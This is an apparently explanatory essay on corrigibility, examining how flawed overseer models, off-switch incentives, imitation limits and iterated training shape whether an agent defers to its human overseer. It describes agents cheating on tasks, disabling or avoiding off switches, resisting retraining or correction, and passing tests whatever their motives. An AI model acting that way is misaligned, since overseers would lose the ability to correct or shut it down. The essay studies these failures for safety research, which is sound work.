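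Even a longer run would not test an overseer that had no examples of cheating to learn from, because one of its classifiers was trained on them. Hugh's model of approval would have to handle tricks that nobody had labelled.

### The same error with different effects

An overseer model can be weak in several ways, and we can't tell which from its average error. Suppose Hugh would rate a polite letter to a supplier 0.8 and a pushy one 0.6. If the model's comparison of the two has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25, Arthur sends the pushy letter about 21 times in 100. If the model instead always overrates pushy letters by 0.25, the mean squared error is the same, but Arthur sends the pushy letter every time.

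More noise makes Arthur's choices closer to coin tosses, which is bad for the supplier but doesn't push Arthur consistently towards one kind of action. A systematic bias does, and its direction determines whether Arthur becomes idle or harmful. A model that overrates doing nothing makes the agent idle, while one that overrates boldness makes it reckless. The random errors in Camera Dropbox were probably closer to a set of small biases than to the noise in the letters, because the experimenters added them to the value of each position, so an agent could return to the same error.

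Arthur can also be wrong about how reliable its model is. For this it helps to let ratings go below zero. Suppose an action scores 1 if Arthur has judged Hugh's wishes correctly and −10 if it has not, while asking Hugh scores 0.8 because it takes up his time. If Arthur is right with probability p, acting has an expected score of

p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10,

which exceeds 0.8 only if p is above about 98.2%.

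| How often the model is right | How often it expects to be right | What Arthur does | True expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | asks | 0.8 |
| 90% | 90% | asks | 0.8 |
| 90% | 99% | acts | −0.1 |
| 99.5% | 95% | asks | 0.8 |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | acts | 0.945 |

A model that is right only 60% of the time does no harm here if its confidence matches its accuracy, though Arthur becomes tiresome by asking Hugh so often. A much more accurate model does harm because it overestimates its reliability, at 99%. This overconfident model also loses more per decision (0.9) than the underconfident model in the fourth row (0.145). Christiano's prediction of an inert Arthur therefore seems right for a crude but well-calibrated model, as long as Arthur can ask Hugh.

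Good average calibration is not enough, because ignorance tends to be concentrated in unfamiliar cases. If Arthur makes 1,000 decisions with 99% confidence in each, and gets all 950 routine ones and 40 of the 50 unusual ones right, it is right 990 times and would pass a test of overall calibration. But it averages −1.2 on the unusual cases and scores 890 in total. It would have scored 990 if it had asked about those 50. A useful test would have to check Arthur's confidence separately on cases unlike its training data, which are the hardest to collect.

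### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a similar choice for a robot that is designed to maximise what a human values but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the action being worth 1 and a 10% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth −0.1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value and switches the robot off only when the action is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 on average, so the robot waits.

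A robot that is certain the action is worth 1 has nothing to learn from the human. If it also thinks that the human wrongly presses the switch one time in twenty, waiting is worth 0.95 and it prefers to act. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|P.

Here P is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain, and less when the human is erratic. Acting alone is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

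In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. These correspond to the harmful and idle agents in the table above.

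Later work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes, such as a penalty for using the human's feedback, can also stop the robot from deferring. The asking example includes such a penalty, and if asking scored 0 instead of 0.8, Arthur would act whenever it was more than about 91% confident. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot with information that the human lacks may have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

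These robots defer because they are unsure what the human values, so they defer less as they become certain, whereas Arthur obeys a shutdown order because it predicts that Hugh would approve of obeying. Arthur can be completely certain of that prediction and still obey. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is formally closer to Arthur, since its AI learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, and needs no built-in doubt about human values.

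Calibration still matters when Arthur chooses between acting and asking. The toddler case also partly applies, since Arthur may wrongly predict that Hugh, on reflection, would have wanted it to keep running. This problem largely disappears if Arthur has learned that Hugh strongly disapproves of being second-guessed about shutdown.

### Orders that the model cannot explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that infer a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot does better by occasionally disobeying. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order.

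A robot that shops for Hugh might assume he cares only about low prices and good taste. Suppose Hugh orders biscuits that cost more and taste worse than another brand, because the other brand contains nuts. No weighting of price and taste explains this choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake and buys the brand with nuts. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model instead makes it more obedient, and it still eventually learns to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models that are too complex over ones that are too simple.

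They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first few orders, even those its model counts as mistakes, and checks whether the model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot remains obedient. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, robots whose models were missing features did better than they had without the trial, and the other robots did no worse.

Carey describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions as one, and the robot always carries out the worse of the two. During the trial, it sees the person choose what it takes to be that single action every time, and concludes that its predictions are perfect. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

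Arthur has some protection against the nut problem because it only has to predict that Hugh would want an order followed, not understand why he gave it. It loses this protection if it works out Hugh's approval entirely from a model of his preferences. It has no protection against Carey's error, however many ratings Hugh supplies, because an overseer model that cannot distinguish two actions must give them the same rating.

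Carey also considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly switches itself off. If the reward exactly replaces what the machine expects to lose, a faulty machine will still avoid its off switch whenever doing so brings some trivial gain, such as spare parts. He prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Engineers could give Arthur such a module too, and Arthur's last safeguard would then depend much less on V̂. Arthur would still have to give a low rating to removing the module.

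### Staying close to a model of Hugh

Another way to compensate for a poor reward is to keep the agent close to what a trusted person would do, which is the purpose of the KL penalty in language-model training. But engineers usually have only a learned imitation of that person, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that relying on an imitation can undermine the protection.

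The argument concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's past behaviour and gives shorter ones more probability. When something unprecedented happens, the data don't contradict the possibility that the person will now switch to some simple new behaviour, so the imitator must give that switch some probability. If describing the switch takes an extra 20 bits of program, the probability is at least about one in a million. An agent can then follow the new behaviour for the rest of its life with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in KL divergence from the imitator. Plans that obtain nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions ("search for whatever scores highest"), so the imitator must give them some probability too, even if the person would never act that way.

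More data barely helps. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, tested for the same effect. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, while a limit kept its KL divergence from Mixtral's ordinary behaviour within 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continuing added very little once both sides had fallen silent. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

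This teacher is idle rather than dangerous only because silence happened to be rewarded. The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that a person would hardly ever show, but not that the highest-scoring plans are simple. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

The theorem does not apply directly to Arthur. The agent in the theorem has a separate reward and uses the imitator only as a limit, so it can exploit even a one-in-a-million possibility. Arthur chooses by expected approval. If its model gives a strange plan a one-in-a-million chance of delighting Hugh and predicts that he will otherwise hate it, the plan's expected rating is close to the minimum and Arthur rejects it. Uncertainty about Hugh's approval therefore makes Arthur cautious. Arthur would face the theorem's problem if engineers used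 an imitation of Hugh as the trusted distribution for a quantilizer, because the limit on harm would then be relative to the imitation and not to Hugh.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every model of the person that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. Suppose three models put the chance that Hugh would send a letter at 50%, 40% and 0%, and the chance that he would wait at 50%, 60% and 100%. The imitator never sends the letter, waits 50% of the time, and asks for help the other 50%. If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never does anything that Hugh would never do, and it asks for help less and less as it learns. Nobody knows how to compute a faithful version efficiently.

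A pessimistic Arthur could judge each action by its lowest plausible rating. If asking scores 0.8 and three overseer models rate a plan 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, an ordinary Arthur acts because the average is 0.83, while the pessimistic one uses the 0.6 and asks. This protects against overconfidence only if the models' ratings differ on actions they can't rate reliably. Three models trained on the same hurried ratings might all give a high rating to the same flawed payroll program.

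### An experiment that could settle it

Heath proposes longer training, repeated runs and more realistic errors. A decisive test would also have to distinguish an agent that is unwilling to cheat from one that is unable to. Farquhar and colleagues have used a suitable method, though only with exact approval. They took an agent that cheated in every game and retrained it with MONA. It stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

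Experimenters could repeat this with learned overseer models, using at least ten runs of a million steps for each. The models should have the same average error but different faults: one noisy, one biased in favour of positions with the camera blocked, one overconfident, and one trained without examples of a blocked camera. The agent should also be able to ask for help for a small penalty. The experimenters would record how often the agent cheats, does the task, asks for help or does nothing, and compare these rates at every stage with those of agents under ordinary training and agents under exact approval.

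If Christiano is right, the skilled cheats will stop cheating under most of these models, even if they then do nothing useful. If they keep cheating, the agents in Heath's runs probably lacked the skill to cheat. Or the noisy model might produce idle agents while the biased one produces cheats. Engineers then could not judge whether an overseer model was safe to use by its accuracy alone, and would have to find out what kind of mistakes it makes.

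## Whether errors shrink or grow as the agent is corrected and replaced

A flawed overseer model could be acceptable if its mistakes shrank over time, but they can also grow. Within a single task, one wrong action can lead Arthur, the agent, into situations where it predicts approval less accurately. Between rounds of training, one overseer model's mistakes can get into the ratings that train the next. If Arthur helps design its successor, it may pass on its mistakes or help remove them.

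### One mistake in a hundred steps

The mathematics of mistakes within a task comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two ways of training it. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the machine learns only from demonstrations, and picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, then

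extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε.

The expert stays on course, so the demonstrations include few examples of how to get back on course. A machine that makes one mistake may end up in an unfamiliar situation and make more.

The other way is to let the machine act, ask the expert what he would have done in each situation it reached, add his answers to the data and train again. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the machine itself reaches, then

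extra cost ≤ uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε is 100. That is the highest cost the task can have, so the first bound guarantees nothing. The second bound limits the extra cost to u. If the expert could repair any mistake at a cost of 1, the machine's mistakes add at most 1 to the cost of the whole task. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as 100, which makes the second bound no better than the first.

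A simple example shows how errors can grow roughly with the square of a task's length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It spends an average of about 0.5 steps off course in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long produces about seventy times as many steps off course. If someone puts the agent back on course after every tenth step, the average for the 100-step task falls to about 5.

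The contrast between the two methods does not always hold. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can stop the loss from growing with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if it may question the expert. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrations alone can keep the loss proportional to the task's length for a given amount of data. This requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a machine that uses a single rule throughout the task and is capable of matching the expert exactly. Training must also penalise the machine heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. For experts who vary, growth with the square of the length is unavoidable without further assumptions. Arthur's overseer, Hugh, probably varies, since people's ratings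 change as they tire.

Christiano's concrete scheme resembles the second method, because Hugh rates a random sample of the actions Arthur proposes. The analogy with imitation is loose, though, because Arthur predicts ratings rather than actions. A wrong prediction does no harm unless it changes which action ranks highest. But Arthur searches for highly rated actions, so it can choose wrongly far more often than the model's average error suggests. The bounds also cap the harm from each step at 1, which fits small mistakes like a clumsy email better than disasters like a collapsed bridge. The quantity u carries over best. A poor model of the overseer is much safer in work where Hugh can undo any single action.

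Language models can also make new mistakes because of old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. If a model's error rate were constant and it never corrected itself, 99% accuracy per step would give it an even chance of completing 69 steps, and 99.9% would give it the same chance of completing 693. To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more errors they put into the history, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

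Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates the skills involved and finds that inserted text disrupts a running count much more than the handling of each step. An agent could therefore judge every action sensibly while losing track of its place in the task. For Arthur, this suggests testing the overseer model both at the start of clean tasks and partway through tasks that have already gone wrong.

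### Mistakes that reach the labels

Hugh needs assistants to help him judge actions he cannot judge alone, and the obvious assistants are earlier approval-directed agents. If an assistant overrates something and Hugh believes the assistant, the mistake becomes part of the training data for the next overseer model.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how readily people adopt an AI assistant's mistakes. Raters checked sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy, and the assistant searched the web and reached its own verdict. On 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, unaided raters did better than it did. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations scored 79.3% when its hidden verdict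 was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

When the experimenters returned to the same pool of raters, who had become more skilled, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy overall. Hugh's assistants might therefore do best to show him evidence without their predictions of his approval.

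A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people would miss many mistakes in any case. It used questions from nine datasets, including some on detecting deception. The AI was wrong on about 31% of the questions analysed. People would have corrected fewer than a third of these mistakes, because they were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when its suggestions were right and had no significant effect when they were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with some subjects but not with detecting deception.

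Hugh could ask a second AI to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to give the same wrong answers when they come from the same developer, are built on the same base, or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. An old Arthur that helps to rate a new one would usually have the same developer and much of the same training.

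Whether the mistakes die out depends on how many get through each round. Let eₙ be the share of bad actions that Hugh's ratings wrongly approve in round n. Suppose he would miss a share h through his own mistakes, and a fraction k of the previous round's errors reaches him through his assistants and gets past him. Then

eₙ₊₁ = h + k·eₙ.

If h is 2% and k is one half, an initial error of 20% falls to 12%, then 8%, then 6%, and eventually settles at 4%, twice what Hugh's own mistakes would produce alone. If k is 1.1, the error grows from 20% to 24% and then 28%. k can exceed 1 because each new agent searches for highly rated actions, which can make the actions its predecessors overrated more common. Nobody has measured k for assistants of this kind.

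In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a case where the trained system's errors could not affect the judge. They trained a small language model for four rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of its answers and retraining the reward model. The judge was a fixed 7-billion-parameter model that stood in for a human and got no help from the system under training. The reward model's predictions came closer to the judge's scores with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best.

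The language model itself was harder to repair. It benefited from the better reward model when Wolf and colleagues restarted it from its original state each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's version, it failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. So if engineers discover that Arthur has learned from a bad overseer model, they should probably correct that model and retrain Arthur from an earlier state, even though Arthur would lose what else it has learned since then.

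### Why an approximate model might be enough

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano considers agents that help build other agents. An agent usually prefers successors that share its preferences. If it has inherited a slightly distorted version of Hugh's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and each generation may add its own. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share Hugh's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but even a rough idea of them includes Hugh's wish for the approximation to improve.

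A range of imperfect agents would therefore develop in the same direction, which Christiano calls a basin of attraction. He compares the usual picture of AI safety to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. Corrigibility should also limit the drift that occurs when many agents are combined into a more capable one, because the agents will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy their corrigibility. Engineers could then watch for distinct failures instead of worrying about every slight inaccuracy.

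The argument requires little accuracy from the overseer model. Suppose Hugh wants to retrain Arthur, and would rate cooperation at 0.9 and obstruction at 0.1. Arthur cooperates unless errors in its model shrink that gap by at least 0.8. A model that was wrong by 0.3 about Hugh's rating of every letter Arthur writes could still be accurate enough for Arthur to let Hugh retrain it.

But cooperation requires someone to know what counts as an improvement. If Arthur proposes the successor that Hugh would rate highest, and Arthur's model has learned from hurried ratings, it may propose one that is even better at pleasing Hugh when he is hurried. The approximation would then get better at predicting hurried approval, which is the wrong target. Christiano also admits that some small changes to a mind would make it go wrong. He hopes designers can restrict which changes are likely to occur, and thinks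 act-based agents do this.

### Drift through ordinary reasoning

Byrnes doubts that wanting to stay corrigible is enough to keep an AI corrigible. He imagines an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants and studies psychology to understand her better. It realises how much she loves her best friend and, because it has learned to adopt her attitudes, begins to care about the friend too. It then decides to help her with everything except hurting the friend. It expects this exception never to matter, but it is no longer fully corrigible, and it may resist if she tries to remove the exception.

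Another participant in the discussion replied that a more intelligent agent should be better at keeping its goals stable, and that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct idea of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. Byrnes answered that an agent may become dangerous before it becomes that good at managing itself. He also questioned the percentage, using the example of an agent that always obeys its supervisor unless this would wipe out Amazonian frogs. The agent looks more than 99.9% corrigible because frogs hardly ever come up, but it would work against any attempt to remove the exception. He said that a definition of "95% corrigible" that guaranteed the agent's help would be very useful, but that someone still has to find one.

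Byrnes's AI comes to care about the friend directly. An agent that really followed Christiano's rule would care about her only as far as it predicted Hugh would approve, so new sympathies could not override his wishes. But Arthur might still predict that Hugh, on reflection, would want it to refuse any order that harmed his friend, including an order to accept retraining that might weaken its protection of her. Byrnes suggests having a stored earlier copy of the agent review later versions and undo changes it judges harmful, though he does not claim this would work.

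### Whether Hugh's own values improve

Hugh's corrections can bring the overseer model closer to his approval on reflection, but they cannot make his approval wise. Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that Hugh and a corrigible Arthur together form a larger agent with a distorted version of Hugh's true values, if it makes sense to say that people can be wrong about their values. Hugh may prefer advisers who confirm what he already believes, or use powerful AI to give himself experiences that change him for the worse, and Arthur would help him do both.

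Showing that the overseer and agent will reach a good outcome requires assuming that imperfect human values also tend to correct themselves. But if they do, an ambitious value learner that starts with slightly wrong values might be corrected in the same way, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigible agents.

One commenter replied that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, since people can recover from being wrong about many particular values if their ways of thinking and learning are sound. Another thought that corrigibility at least avoids making mistakes permanent, whereas a value learner might lock in its best guess. Dai was not persuaded, because a person who doesn't want to hear criticism can use a corrigible AI to make his own mistakes permanent. He added that people could inspect what a value learner had learned about their attitudes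 to criticism, and might be alarmed enough to act.

Dai objects to the step from better predictions to a good outcome, not to the claim that Arthur's predictions would improve. No experiment on overseer models could settle this objection.

### Flaws that do not show in the lake

Gillen's objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* is about the people doing the correcting. He imagines builders designing a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive a storm after ten years at sea, but can be tested only on a lake. The builders soon find and fix the leaks and the drag. After that the ship passes every test, and they can learn nothing more from the lake. Whether the ship survives the storm depends on how well they can calculate the force of the waves and the effects of rust and salt.

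The conditions that expose an AI's flaws might not arise until it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects testing to lead to improvements only until the visible flaws are gone. Suppose an overseer model has 100 flaws, of which tests can reveal 90, and engineers remove half of the visible ones in each round. After seven rounds the tests reveal fewer than one flaw, but about eleven remain, including the ten that the tests can't detect.

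Machine learning makes this worse, he argues, because the easiest repair is to train on examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour stops, but nobody knows whether its cause has gone or the system has only learned to pass the test. The AI may be willing to help, but like the engineers, it can only speculate about the effects of a big change in its circumstances before the change happens. Gillen also described how an imagined overseer could fail in this way. He considers the iterative path almost certain to fail.

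Several people have suggested ways round the problem. Engineers could take the AI through each change slowly, training against any failures they find. One commenter compared this to taking the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day and studying the sensor readings. Gillen replies that a very capable AI would recognise the tests and could pass them whatever its motives, and that the repairs would still be superficial. Reading the AI's reasoning might reveal more, but he points out that an agent cannot write down a thought it has not had yet. He also expects engineers to retrain the AI whenever its reasoning looks worrying, until the signs disappear.

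Gillen allows that some changes might be gradual enough for the AI to report them. A commenter gave the example of people who lose their religious faith in stages, and compared the engineers to a pastor who hears and answers each doubt. Gillen thought this a decent analogy and agreed that such a process can sometimes be caught in time.

His argument depends on how different the sea is from the lake. One reader noted that if the two are alike, builders can be safe by making the hull twice as strong as the lake requires. For approval-directed agents, the difference is smaller if Hugh keeps rating a sample of Arthur's actions during use, because testing then never stops. This helps with flaws that cause small, visible mistakes first, but not if the first sign of a flaw is an irreversible act or if Hugh cannot recognise the mistake.

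OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with both the view that errors grow as agents are replaced and the view that correction shrinks them. The new model lacked its predecessor's restraint, but researchers noticed this before the release, so testing could still detect the problem.

### Near in behaviour, far in design

In 2024 Max Harms proposed building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. He withdrew parts of the proposal in 2025, partly because of Gillen's arguments, but he still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole.

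One problem was that "nearly corrigible" can describe an agent's behaviour or its design. Two agents may behave almost identically but work very differently inside, and a small change to an agent's internal workings may completely alter its behaviour. Harms imagines that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Judged by the networks' behaviour, engineers would seem to have almost succeeded, but to achieve perfect corrigibility they would have to abandon neural networks and build a new kind of mind. The two reporters in Christiano's diamond vault example show the same difficulty, since there may be no small correction that turns the human simulator into the direct translator.

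Harms also found a serious mistake in his mathematics. He had measured a person's power as how well outcomes satisfy the person's wishes when his instructions express them, minus how well outcomes satisfy those same wishes when his instructions express someone else's. The AI was supposed to maximise this difference by being obedient, but it can also raise it by making outcomes terrible for the person's wishes when his instructions express someone else's.

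Suppose people are equally likely to want apples or pears, and the right fruit is worth 1, the wrong fruit 0, and a ruined world −100. When the two randomly drawn wishes are the same, the two quantities cancel whatever the AI does. When they differ, an obedient AI scores 1 − 0 = 1, so its average is 0.5. Now suppose an AI obeys only if a person's instructions conflict with their real wishes, and ruins the world if they match. When the two drawn wishes differ, this AI scores 1 − (−100) = 101, so its average is 50.5. Real people's instructions usually match their wishes, so this AI would ruin the world. Harms says that none of the other researchers who read the work seemed to notice.

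The mistake is specific to his formula, since Christiano's rule has no such subtraction. But the mistake shows that a definition can look close to corrigibility to every reader and still reward incorrigible behavior.

### Paying the agent to accept changes

Rubi Hudson's construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* does not assume that the agent wants to improve. It removes the agent's reason to resist. Each action comes with an extra choice, to accept or refuse changes to the agent's goal, and refusing is free. The agent estimates Q(a, refuse), the total reward it would get under its original goal by taking action a and refusing changes. Its new reward is

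R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ
R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse),

where δ is a small bonus. It receives this reward at once, and later rewards do not count.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first reduces that by 1, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the switch. Under its original goal, an agent that cannot refuse shutdown unplugs the switch, because the expected value is 9 if it does and 5 if it simply works. Once it can refuse without penalty, working is worth 10 and unplugging only 9. The new reward gives 10 + δ for working and accepting shutdown, so the agent works and leaves the switch alone.

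Hudson points out that the agent still has an incentive to accept however inaccurate the estimate is, as long as the same estimate is used in both rewards. If Q is wrong by 50, both rewards are wrong by 50, and the reward for accepting is still δ higher. This requires less than Christiano's argument, in which Arthur has to predict correctly that Hugh wants to be able to change it.

But this protection does not extend to the choice between actions. If the agent underrates plain work by 2 and judges unplugging correctly, it compares 8 + δ with 9 + δ and unplugs the switch, while formally accepting all changes. The estimate therefore has to be accurate to within the cost of the sabotage for the agent to recognize that sabotage is wasted effort. For this reason, Hudson advises making the official channel for changes costly to disrupt. In addition, Q estimates what happens when the agent refuses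 changes, a situation the trained agent avoids because it learns to accept them.

In a small grid world, agents trained this way usually disabled an illegitimate shutdown signal and respected a legitimate one. Agents trained with the other methods almost never did both. In a second test, an agent picking fruit could be told to stop picking unripe fruit. The agent trained this way came closest to the intended behaviour, although simply giving the agent a large reward for accepting the change worked nearly as well. Neither test used a language model.

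Hudson extends the construction to successors by giving each agent the same right to refuse, without penalty, changes to every agent it creates, and by penalising it for creating any that would resist correction. Engineers would have to define when one agent has created another, which is difficult if the first only writes code that someone else runs. People would also still have to notice that something is wrong and know what to change, and a system that accepts every correction can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.
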